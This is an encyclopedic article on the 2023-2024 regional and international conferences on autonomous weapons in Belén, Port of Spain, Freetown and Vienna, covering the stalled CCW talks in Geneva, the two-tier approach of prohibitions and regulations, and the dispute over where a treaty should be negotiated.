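# Regional conferences on autonomous weapons: Belén, Port of Spain, Freetown and Vienna

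## Why some states looked beyond the UN weapons convention

In 2023 and 2024, Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, Sierra Leone and Austria each hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons. The first three conferences ended with regional texts that call for a binding treaty, and the worldwide meeting in Vienna ended with a summary by its Austrian chair. Governments had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By the end of 2022, a number of them had begun to doubt that the Geneva talks would ever produce rules.

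### The weapons and the convention

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapons system as a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Many states use this definition or a similar one. According to the ICRC's position paper (2021), the weapon's sensors detect something in the surroundings, software compares it with a "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. A profile describes a type of target rather than a specific one; Davison, in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Bruun (2024) points out in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon that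 can strike without human input still counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it.

By this definition, autonomous weapons are not new. Mines are a crude version. Warships carry air defence systems that fire on incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) attack radars without an operator selecting them. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from landmines. But it worried that many remote-controlled weapons, which could already find and track targets, would need only a software upgrade to fire on their own. Five years later, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* described autonomous weapons as "spreading fast".

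The CCW opened for signature in 1981 and had 128 states parties in November 2026, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). It is a framework treaty with five separate protocols that contain the rules on particular weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in Geneva would become the sixth protocol. The protocol on blinding lasers is the best example of the convention working, since it banned the weapon before armies had adopted it widely.

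Talks on autonomous weapons began under the convention in 2014. Since 2017 states have held them in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is open to every party. The group makes recommendations to the parties, which make decisions at yearly meetings and at a larger review conference every five years.

### What the states agreed on, and what they did not

The main product of the first years was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, and humans, not machines, remain responsible for their use. The principle about the forum calls the CCW "an appropriate framework", and Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) takes the word "an" as a sign that other frameworks are possible.

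Saying that the law applies did not settle what it requires. At the 2021 sessions, according to *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* by Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that the law calls for value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that machines might help armies comply. The ICRC thinks this last argument makes the wrong comparison. Humans fight in both cases, so it thinks the comparison should be between weapons whose targets they pick and weapons whose targets they do not. That seems right, though it does not show that weapons whose targets humans pick will always do less harm.

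Around the same time, many states settled on a two-tier approach to new rules, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) had outlined a version of it two years earlier. The ICRC's proposal, for example, would prohibit an armed quadcopter that uses facial recognition to find and shoot people by itself, because it would ban every autonomous weapon designed or used to apply force to people. It would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A warship's air defence system would remain legal but regulated. Its operators would have to confine it to military targets, limit where and for how long it runs, and keep someone at hand who can switch it off.

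States disagreed about which autonomous weapons to ban. In 2021, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that a rule against targeting people with autonomous weapons was legally feasible. The ban that came close to general acceptance covered only autonomous weapons that no one can use in compliance with IHL. A government could accept that ban and still maintain that using its quadcopter against enemy soldiers complies with IHL. In January 2024, SIPRI asked a group of military lawyers, government advisers and other experts to consider two hypothetical loitering munitions, one built to attack armour and one to attack people. Bruun found that the experts seemed to agree that humans should make targeting decisions, but they disagreed about which targets to allow and whether to permit such weapons near civilians.

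Many states want the dividing line to be "meaningful human control", a standard of human judgement and control over the use of force that governments define differently. In 2021 most delegations wanted the words "human control" in the group's recommendations, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that refused. The alternatives were "judgement" and "involvement". The choice of word matters. A commander who concludes before launch that an area holds only enemy tanks has exercised judgement, even if nobody can call the weapon back afterwards, but it is much more doubtful that the commander has control.

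### How one objection stops a text

In other treaty talks, states settle disagreements like these by voting, but the CCW works by consensus, which a UN legal opinion of 2005 defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A chair circulates a draft, delegations propose changes over several sessions, and the text passes only if no state party objects. If 124 of 125 parties want a paragraph and one objects, the others must remove it or rewrite it until that state drops its objection. The rule is formally the same for every state, but Human Rights Watch argues that a major power can block alone without much thought, while a small state that tries it risks alienating allies it needs.

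In 2021 the expert group met for 20 days, more than in any previous year, to prepare recommendations for the December review conference. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a political declaration recording what the group had agreed, together with a new mandate. The draft mandate was to "negotiate an instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). India, Turkey and the United States called the declaration premature. The United States also thought that the word "instrument" prejudged the outcome, and Russia wanted only to renew the old mandate. On the last day the group dropped the substantive parts of the draft and adopted a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had considered various proposals and reached no consensus. The rest of the draft appeared only in a chair's summary, which has less standing than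 an agreed text.

The review conference met the following week and achieved little more. It told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave it ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, complained in a joint statement, saying that countries should invoke the consensus practice "responsibly and seldom".

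Sources differ on which states blocked progress. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, lists Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opponents of a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots campaign named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, and The Japan Times (2021) opened its report with Japan and the United States. Bruun, who was not campaigning, records that many delegations regarded Russia in particular as a significant obstacle. Acheson writes in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* that on the final day of the review conference, the Russian delegates kept repeating that their position had not changed while passage after passage was cut from the text.

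These lists group together governments that wanted different things. Russia held that existing law was enough and would accept at most a non-binding manual, while the United States was promoting a voluntary code of conduct. Neither position would have led to a treaty, but states that wanted one could at least imagine a deal with the United States.

In March 2022 a single state did stop the work. Russia had invaded Ukraine the month before, and its delegates said that sanctions kept them from travelling to Geneva. Russia therefore refused to adopt the agenda. The group lost two of its five days to the procedural dispute and spent the other three in informal sessions behind closed doors. In July Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, until the chair ruled against them. That session closed with a recommendation to extend the existing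 mandate. (At the review conference of November 2026 Russia was still refusing the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports.)

### Treaties made elsewhere

Brazil, Chile and Mexico had already declared at the end of the 2021 conference that they were willing to consider another path, according to *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022). Two such paths existed, and states had used both after talks in a consensus forum failed.

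One alternative is an independent process, in which a group of willing governments negotiates outside the UN. A CCW review conference in 1995 and 1996 produced only a complicated protocol on landmines, although many states wanted a ban. Canada then invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty by the end of the following year. They did so in December 1997. Only states that had signed a declaration in favour of a ban could take full part in the final negotiations. The rules allowed decisions on substance by a two-thirds vote, but no vote was needed. American negotiators asked for a geographic exception and did not get it, and the United States stayed out, as did China and Russia. By 2022 the treaty had 164 parties.

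Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. After the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to open negotiations, 46 states endorsed a Norwegian-led declaration in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the finished convention in Dublin in May 2008. China, Russia and the United States again did not take part, but more than half of the countries that held stocks of the weapon did.

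The other route is through the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. In 2016, 123 states voted for a resolution to convene negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons. The negotiating conference met for one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July, then adopted the treaty with one state against and one abstaining. Under a consensus rule, the vote against, cast by the Netherlands, would have blocked the treaty. Most other opponents, including all the nuclear-armed states, did not attend. The UN setting also gave campaigners less access: they had sat in on nearly everything in the two independent processes, but were excluded while states negotiated the final text.

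Human Rights Watch concludes from these cases that states which share a goal, can vote and set themselves a deadline will finish quickly. The negotiations were quick, but in each case they followed earlier work that this timing leaves out. Before negotiations on the nuclear ban began, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and a UN working group met after that. In October 2025 nearly 100 civil society groups warned, in Human Rights Watch's *Joint civil society statement on humanitarian disarmament* (2025), of attacks on humanitarian disarmament law as a whole and of continuing use of landmines and cluster munitions. The largest military powers also stayed outside all three treaties, so governments kept arguing over whether an autonomous weapons treaty without those powers would be worth having.

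Moving talks to another forum also changes which states take part. Many Caribbean states are not parties to the CCW. States outside the convention may attend the expert group as observers, but the group's 2022 report (United Nations, 2022) lists only Singapore as having done so. The 2023 meeting of Latin American and Caribbean governments in Costa Rica included Caribbean states that had no seat at the Geneva talks, according to Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023).

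### Seventy states in New York

On 21 October 2022 Austria read out the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The 70 included Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, which later hosted conferences, and, more surprisingly, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Russia, China, India, Israel and Turkey did not join. The Bahamas was the only member of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) that did.

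Austria could assemble such a group because the text committed states to little. The 70 states noted a convergence on the two-tier approach, in the version that prohibits weapons no one can use lawfully and regulates the rest. They called for human beings to exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement", which combined the three rival terms from Geneva, and they spoke of "internationally agreed rules and limits" without saying whether these should be binding. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022) acknowledges that Austria drafted the text for broad appeal and left open both the need for a treaty and the choice of forum. Article 36 valued the statement mainly for bringing these states together, and urged states to build on it in meetings outside the CCW during 2023. The 70 states had already welcomed one such meeting, a regional conference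 that Costa Rica had offered to host on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons.

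## 2023: the Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM declaration

Costa Rica held its conference on 23 and 24 February 2023 with a local non-governmental organisation, the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM). It was the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) gives the venue as Belén, in the province of Heredia, although many reports place it in neighbouring San José. The final text, the Belén Communiqué, is named after the venue. The hosts were impatient for a treaty. "We cannot wait any longer", Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, had told an earlier meeting, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023).

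### Who attended and who signed

Reports differ on how many states endorsed the communiqué. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) give "more than 30". Article 36, The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* and Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* give 33. The ICRC gave 33 in a speech by its president and 32 in *Autonomous weapons* (2023).

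The best figure is 33, which would mean that the whole region endorsed the text, since Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent states. Scoop lists only 29 of them as participants. Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and Saint Kitts and Nevis are missing, so if 33 is right, they must have endorsed the communiqué without attending. That may be why *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, which Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch wrote for Just Security the following month, uses the more cautious "nearly every country".

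The Caribbean turnout was the bigger change. Eleven CARICOM members came to Belén, though only one, the Bahamas, had joined Austria's joint statement in New York four months earlier.

Thirteen countries from outside the region sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States had both resisted a treaty in Geneva. They could join the discussions in Belén, but the communiqué did not require their agreement.

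### The text of the communiqué

The signatories warned that new technologies raise questions about "the role of humans in warfare". They called it "paramount" to keep meaningful human control, because losing it would further dehumanise war and make it harder to hold individuals and states responsible for what the weapons do. The legal sources they cited include IHL, the UN Charter and human rights law. Including human rights law broadens the subject because, unlike IHL, it also applies outside armed conflict, for example to police and border guards.

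They also invoked the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under this clause, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war when no treaty covers their case. The clause is relevant to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals with them specifically. Some lawyers think the clause could by itself make a weapon unlawful if the public finds the weapon abhorrent enough, while others think it only reminds states that customary law continues to apply.

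The signatories did not have to settle that dispute, because they used the Martens Clause as a reason for making new law. The clearest example is SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), which heads of state and government from Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra issued a month later at a summit in Santo Domingo. It closely echoes the communiqué and names humanity and public conscience among the principles on which states should base new prohibitions and regulations, so a government that considers the clause weak law could still sign it.

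The communiqué's central commitment is to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty that contains both prohibitions and regulations. The signatories did not begin negotiating the treaty or specify which weapons it should prohibit. At the conference, Docherty (2023), in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, singled out weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control. The commitment names neither category, which probably made it easier for 33 governments to agree.

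The signatories of the communiqué did not choose a forum. They referred to the CCW and to "other multilateral fora", and Just Security reports that Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago were open to using the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Amnesty International welcomed a decision to work "in alternative forums", but the text does not go that far. Costa Rica went on to use both the General Assembly and the CCW. Later in 2023 it told the General Assembly that, in line with the communiqué, it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico. In November it addressed the CCW parties in Geneva on behalf of the signatories that belonged to the convention. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) records that Costa Rica described a protocol to the CCW there as one way to get a treaty.

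Other regional forums quickly expressed support. The leaders in Santo Domingo repeated the commitment to promote negotiations but left out the word "urgent". *Regulating autonomous weapons* (Orr, 2023) also lists resolutions by the General Assembly of the Organization of American States and the Central American Parliament, and a communiqué by the Central American Integration System, all from the same year. These texts come largely from the same governments, with the exceptions of Spain, Portugal and Andorra, so they show more that the position was firm than that it was gaining supporters.

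### Two voluntary texts from the same month

On 16 February, a week before the Belén conference, two other texts on military AI appeared, neither of them binding. One came from a summit in The Hague on the responsible use of AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea. The other was a draft political declaration by the United States.

The summit's "call to action" is based on two risks. Armed forces that adopt AI too late may be at a military disadvantage, and those that adopt it without enough research and testing may cause unintended harm. The call therefore invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. The Netherlands published a list of 57 countries that had endorsed it.

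The US State Department described its draft as "non-legally binding guidelines describing best practices". This was consistent with the US argument in 2021 that IHL and national efforts to implement it were enough, as recorded in Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). A government that thinks the law is adequate will look to improve how armed forces apply it, and guidelines can spread good practice without years of treaty talks. When the State Department published the draft, it did not say which countries might endorse it or when it would be final.

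Campaigners disliked both texts. Stop Killer Robots complained of "vague and incoherent visions" with no clear rules or limits. Docherty and Wareham argued in Just Security that the texts accept the development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing law, and that they might even encourage more investment. In their view, voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to appear active. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty, ranks the American commitments among the weakest non-binding commitments that states have proposed.

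Neither text would stop a state from building any particular weapon, but both deal with military AI in general, so they understandably offer less on autonomous weapons than a conference devoted to them. The charge of avoiding new law fits the United States much better than the Netherlands, whose foreign ministry has told parliament that it will pursue an international ban, for example through a CCW protocol. The ICRC, which wants a treaty as much as the campaigners do, cited the summit in The Hague alongside the Belén Communiqué as evidence of an "appetite for political action". A government can want both good practice now and a treaty later. Campaigners worry that governments will use good practice as an excuse to drop the treaty, and in February 2023 it was too early to tell whether they would.

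### The Caribbean and the convention

Before Caribbean governments adopted the next regional declaration, they discussed joining the CCW, the convention that many campaigners wanted to abandon. In July 2023 CARICOM held a two-day workshop in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, on "universalization" of the CCW, which means getting every state to join. The country's attorney general, Reginald Armour, told participants that the region was not immune to the risks of autonomous weapons and must not hesitate in its preparations, according to Caribbean Times' *Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons*. *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"* (Richards, 2023) reports that Melanie Regimbal of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs described the aim as bringing in the many Caribbean states that were not parties.

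The region was therefore not simply abandoning the Geneva talks. Joining the CCW made sense even for a government that expected little from them, because a state must be a party to the convention before it can join one of its protocols. The Caribbean states would want to join any protocol on autonomous weapons, and they could still turn to the General Assembly if the talks failed to produce one.

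### The Port of Spain conference

On 5 and 6 September 2023 governments met in Port of Spain again, this time for a conference on the human impacts of autonomous weapons. CARICOM's Implementation Agency for Crime and Security (IMPACS) hosted it, working with the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, the Stop Killer Robots campaign and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the campaign. Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde, was among the opening speakers. CARICOM (2023) also lists some unlikely participants for a disarmament meeting, such as the Caribbean Court of Justice and the regional public health agency.

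Two campaigning groups helped organise the conference, so it was unlikely to produce a text opposing a treaty. The groups also shaped the reporting, since Richards wrote for a media project that Soka Gakkai International helped to run. The national statements that Richards quotes still differed. Trinidad and Tobago stressed that the weapons might kill indiscriminately and supported binding rules. Belize wanted discussions that could open treaty negotiations. Barbados acknowledged that autonomous weapons might bring a significant military advantage, but weighed this against the loss of human control over critical decisions.

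The conference adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems on its second day. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes its main provision, which is much more specific than anything in the Belén commitment. The Caribbean governments pledged to work towards a treaty that would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" autonomous weapons capable of using force without meaningful human control, prohibit those "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and regulate the rest.

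The declaration follows the two-tier approach and includes the ICRC's preferred bans, which Orr, the ICRC's regional director, had asked the conference for. The expert group in Geneva had agreed in May only that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with IHL, and the ICRC objected that this adds nothing to existing law. The word "employed" gives the Caribbean ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons a wide reach. A loitering munition built to destroy armoured vehicles would be legal under the ban until somebody used it against people. The ban on uncontrollable weapons would be harder to apply, since governments still define meaningful human control differently.

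### Gangs, borders and small states

Other clauses show why the subject mattered to a region with small armed forces and no wars between its members. The governments wanted a treaty that takes account of "the risks of diversion to non-state actors", including armed groups and terrorists. CARICOM adds gangs and other criminals, and complains that international discussions have concentrated on war. Richards connects the concern with a rise in murders in Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas. The fear is that gangs will get weapons made for armies, as they already get other weapons.

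Neither CARICOM nor Richards cites a case of a Caribbean gang using an autonomous weapon, so this was a worry about the future. A treaty would bind only states, so it would have to help indirectly. If fewer states made and sold such weapons, gangs would have fewer to steal or smuggle. The landmine convention works this way, since it bans production and transfer as well as use, and Orr notes that every CARICOM member state has ratified it. But limits on the arms trade would not help much if a gang could make a commercial drone autonomous with a software update.

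The declaration also makes the use of these weapons in law enforcement and border security an explicit concern for the treaty. Belén's signatories had hinted at this by citing human rights law, but their warnings were mostly about warfare. Domestic use fits badly with the CCW, where the talks have been about IHL. A protocol limited to armed conflict would not cover a police drone that chose its own targets during a peacetime raid. The governments also called for attention to discrimination by race, nationality, class, religion, gender and age, which matters for any weapon that identifies people from sensor data.

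Small states also cannot match the technology or easily follow the diplomacy. In the declaration, the Caribbean governments asked international organisations, donors, companies and universities for money and technical help so that they could take a real part in the talks. They also warned that "technological disparities" could leave them more vulnerable. To make up for their size, they agreed to take a common position in every relevant forum and to promote it with the help of IMPACS. The Belén Communiqué had given the CCW and other forums equal standing, whereas the CARICOM declaration singled out the General Assembly. It encouraged "engagement" there but did not propose that the Assembly negotiate the treaty.

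Despite all this detail, the declaration's commitment to negotiate was about as cautious as the Belén Communiqué's. CARICOM's headline announced a call for "urgent negotiation", but the words it quotes from the declaration are "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument. Elsewhere in the declaration, the governments agreed to collaborate on "endeavours aimed at negotiating" one. The declaration also anticipated national laws that would follow a treaty. In Trinidad and Tobago, Armour did not intend to wait for a treaty and planned to ask the cabinet to let the country's Law Reform Commission work on a policy for legislation.

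### Luxembourg and Manila

Two further meetings in 2023 seem to have produced no declaration. At a conference in Luxembourg in April, experts stressed the need for meaningful human control. In Manila in December, the Philippines gathered views from the Indo-Pacific, including the concern that autonomous weapons could escalate existing conflicts. The Future of Life Institute's guide lists both meetings in its timeline but has no text from either in its comparison of declarations and communiqués. In the Indo-Pacific, at least, a text like Belén's would have been far harder to agree on. Of the ten states that the guide names as opposing treaty negotiations, four (Australia, India, Japan and South Korea) are in that region and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean.

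## 2024: the Freetown and Vienna conferences

On 17 and 18 April 2024, Sierra Leone hosted the first African regional conference on autonomous weapons in Freetown, its capital. It invited the fifteen countries that were then members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The idea came from Sierra Leone's mission in Geneva, and a local organisation, the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, helped with the arrangements. Costa Rica also supported the conference. Guillermet-Fernández, by then its ambassador in Geneva, spoke at a preparatory meeting for West African ambassadors two weeks before the conference, according to The Calabash Newspaper's *Freetown to Host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024).

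### West African reasons for a treaty

Sierra Leone has been through a civil war, and its president, Julius Maada Bio, is a former soldier who served as a peacekeeper in Liberia. In his *Keynote Address* (2024), he called the "ease of replication and transfer" of autonomous weapons alarming and warned that insurgents, terrorists and criminals could use them to destabilise governments. He did not object to advanced technology as such, but he wanted West Africa to help shape the rules for it rather than just receive them.

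The delegates gave similar reasons in the final text, ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024). They wrote that weak international regulation of the arms trade had already aggravated armed conflict, terrorism and unrest in the region. They warned that autonomous weapons might become easy to copy, and that criminal networks and armed groups would then trade in them too. Customs officers can search a lorry for rifles, but the software that makes a drone autonomous can cross a border without a vehicle. The delegates also feared an arms race that would undo the region's efforts to build peace through economic and political integration.

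Lansana Gberie, the Sierra Leonean ambassador who organised the conference, was worried about strong states as well as armed groups. In *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (Ighobor, 2024), he said that the weapons could let highly militarised countries "inflict violence with impunity", and that spending on them diverts money from peacebuilding and development. Controls on production and sale, which the Caribbean governments also had reason to want, would not restrain powerful armies. For that, a treaty would need limits on use that those armies accept, which are much harder to get.

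African states had asked for a treaty before, and the delegates in Freetown recalled two texts from 2021. In Resolution 473, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights drew attention to the need for meaningful human control over autonomy in weapons and for respect for human dignity in the use of AI and robotics. The same year, the African Group of states told the expert group in Geneva that it wanted a new binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Some ECOWAS members, however, had never joined the CCW or taken part in the debate, and Gberie valued the conference for bringing them into it.

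### What the communiqué commits its signatories to

The delegates committed to supporting the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with specific prohibitions and regulations. They also committed to strengthening regional cooperation, advancing common positions on autonomous weapons, and working with international organisations, civil society and academia. They endorsed "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position" and pledged to carry it out together.

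The first commitment is the strongest. It is as urgent as the Belén Communiqué and goes slightly further than the Caribbean governments, who had promised only the "urgent pursuit" of a treaty. The delegates were much vaguer than the Caribbean governments about what a treaty should contain. They took note of the CARICOM declaration, with its ban on weapons that target people, but did not commit to any such ban. They also did not say which other weapons a treaty should prohibit, or where states should negotiate it.

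The commitment to a regional position is oddly worded, because the delegates promised to work towards a position but also described it as already "articulated" in the communiqué. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, had opened the conference hoping that it would decide on one. Kamara (2024), in *Bio commits to addressing autonomous weapons challenges*, reports that after the adoption Gberie told reporters only that the conference would help to forge a position. Conteh (2024), in *As it Ends 2-Day Conference in Freetown… ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué*, writes that the communiqué details ECOWAS's position, but it details little beyond the wish for a treaty.

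The delegates also passed over an African Union recommendation to include autonomous weapons in "the ECOWAS Convention", presumably ECOWAS's existing treaty on small arms. West Africa could then have had its own binding rules while the worldwide talks in Geneva and New York continued. Those rules would have done little about the armies of distant powers, but the delegates were mainly concerned about the spread of weapons within the region.

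### Which states attended

The communiqué does not list its signatories. It was issued in the name of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States", which could mean all fifteen or only some. Conteh names ministers from Sierra Leone and The Gambia among the opening speakers. This Day's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024) mentions other ECOWAS foreign ministers but does not identify them.

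The most doubtful cases are Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose military governments had announced in January that they were leaving ECOWAS. The communiqué formally covers them because the bloc requires a year's notice, as GZERO Media's *ECOWAS “officially” loses three junta-run states* points out. UNOWAS, the UN office for West Africa and the Sahel, dates their formal withdrawal to 29 January 2025. But the communiqué is unlikely to reflect their views. Mali had been one of only four states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and in July 2024 all three leaders ruled out a return to the bloc, according to Arab News' *Military leaders of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso rule out returning* (2024). The Freetown text is therefore not enough to count all fifteen member states as supporters of a treaty.

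### Vienna

Eleven days after the Freetown conference closed, Austria opened a far larger one at the Hofburg palace in Vienna. More than 1,000 people attended on 29 and 30 April, including delegates from 144 states. In a submission to the UN, Austria (2024) called it the largest global gathering on autonomous weapons so far. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) reports that the foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke and that Pope Francis sent a message.

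The United States had held a smaller meeting in March for the countries that had signed its voluntary declaration on military AI. Austria wanted its conference to discuss binding law as well as voluntary measures. Alexander Kmentt, who headed disarmament policy at the Austrian foreign ministry, told Klare (2024, *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*) that the conference should also pursue the more immediate aim of encouraging states to send their views to the UN Secretary-General, who was preparing a report for the General Assembly.

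Four panels of experts followed two panels of ministers and other prominent speakers. The experts discussed the technology and its effect on conflict, human control and legal accountability, human dignity and the ethics of algorithms, and the future relations between people and machines. The conference set aside only the last afternoon for statements. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists 56 delegations that spoke then, including the United States, Russia and China, but not India or Israel.

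Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, described the present as "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", which became the conference's best-known phrase. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later argued for international control of nuclear weapons. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat, explains in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that the phrase means there is still a chance to regulate autonomous weapons before they spread.

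The comparison conveys urgency well, but it is not exact. Oppenheimer argued for control after the bomb had destroyed two cities, and governments did not achieve it. Atomic bombs also need scarce materials that inspectors can look for. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, writes that autonomous weapons will be cheap and will spread easily, so in that respect they may be harder to control.

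Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gave the keynote speech. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* reports that he stressed the targeting of people as the most pressing ethical issue. On the choice of forum, he described the CCW as "completely paralysed" by its consensus rule, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* (2024).

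Some government speakers were more measured about the law. Norway's state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, said that international humanitarian law already applied to autonomous weapons and was not an "empty room". He still wanted a binding instrument to clarify how the law applied, and a ban on weapons that operate outside all human control.

### The chair's summary

Kmentt read out the chair's summary at the end of the second day. According to Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, its central finding was a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach. Under this approach, states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law "or that are ethically unacceptable", and regulate the rest. The ethical ground is the important addition to what the 70 states had said in New York in 2022, because it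 leaves room to argue that autonomous attacks on enemy soldiers are unacceptable even if a government considers them lawful.

The summary also covers accountability, human rights law, Tallinn's concern and the danger that machines reacting to one another will escalate a conflict. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) quotes a line calling the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue". Article 36 gives the wording as "the most pressing", but neither version amounts to a ban.

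Austria's own proposal, submitted to the UN, is more precise but also qualified. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", or that offends the principles of humanity or the public conscience. If every such attack violates human dignity, the prohibition is the same as the Caribbean ban. If only some do, it is narrower, and governments would have to agree on which attacks those are. The proposal is clearer about human control, requiring an operator to understand how the weapon functions and assess where it will be used. The operator may then have to limit its running time, area, number of attacks and types of target.

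The summary records a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for "an international legal instrument". It is less clear whose commitment this was, because the participants did not adopt the text together. The newspaper Dawn nevertheless attributed it to "the group". A chair's summary is the host's account of a meeting, and delegations do not negotiate it line by line. Austria could therefore describe a convergence without giving any of the 144 states a veto over the description, but attending the conference did not commit a state to anything.

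Austria therefore invited states to associate themselves with the summary's "key points". It is not clear how many did. Article 36 describes the invitation but gives no number, and Austria's submission does not mention any endorsements. Governments that missed this opportunity could sign a pledge later that year at the RCRC Conference, a worldwide meeting of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The pledge, on the conference's page *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, repeats the Vienna commitment almost word for word and adds that the instrument should ensure meaningful human control.

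Austria sent the summary to the Secretary-General as material for his report. A United Nations (2024) record of the expert group's work in Geneva cites both the Vienna summary and the Freetown communiqué, and notes that a number of delegations wanted to negotiate a sixth protocol to the CCW.

### The dispute over forum

Delegates in Vienna agreed far more about human control than about where to negotiate. According to Klare, the states that favoured treaty negotiations included Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States indicated that the CCW was still the most appropriate forum.

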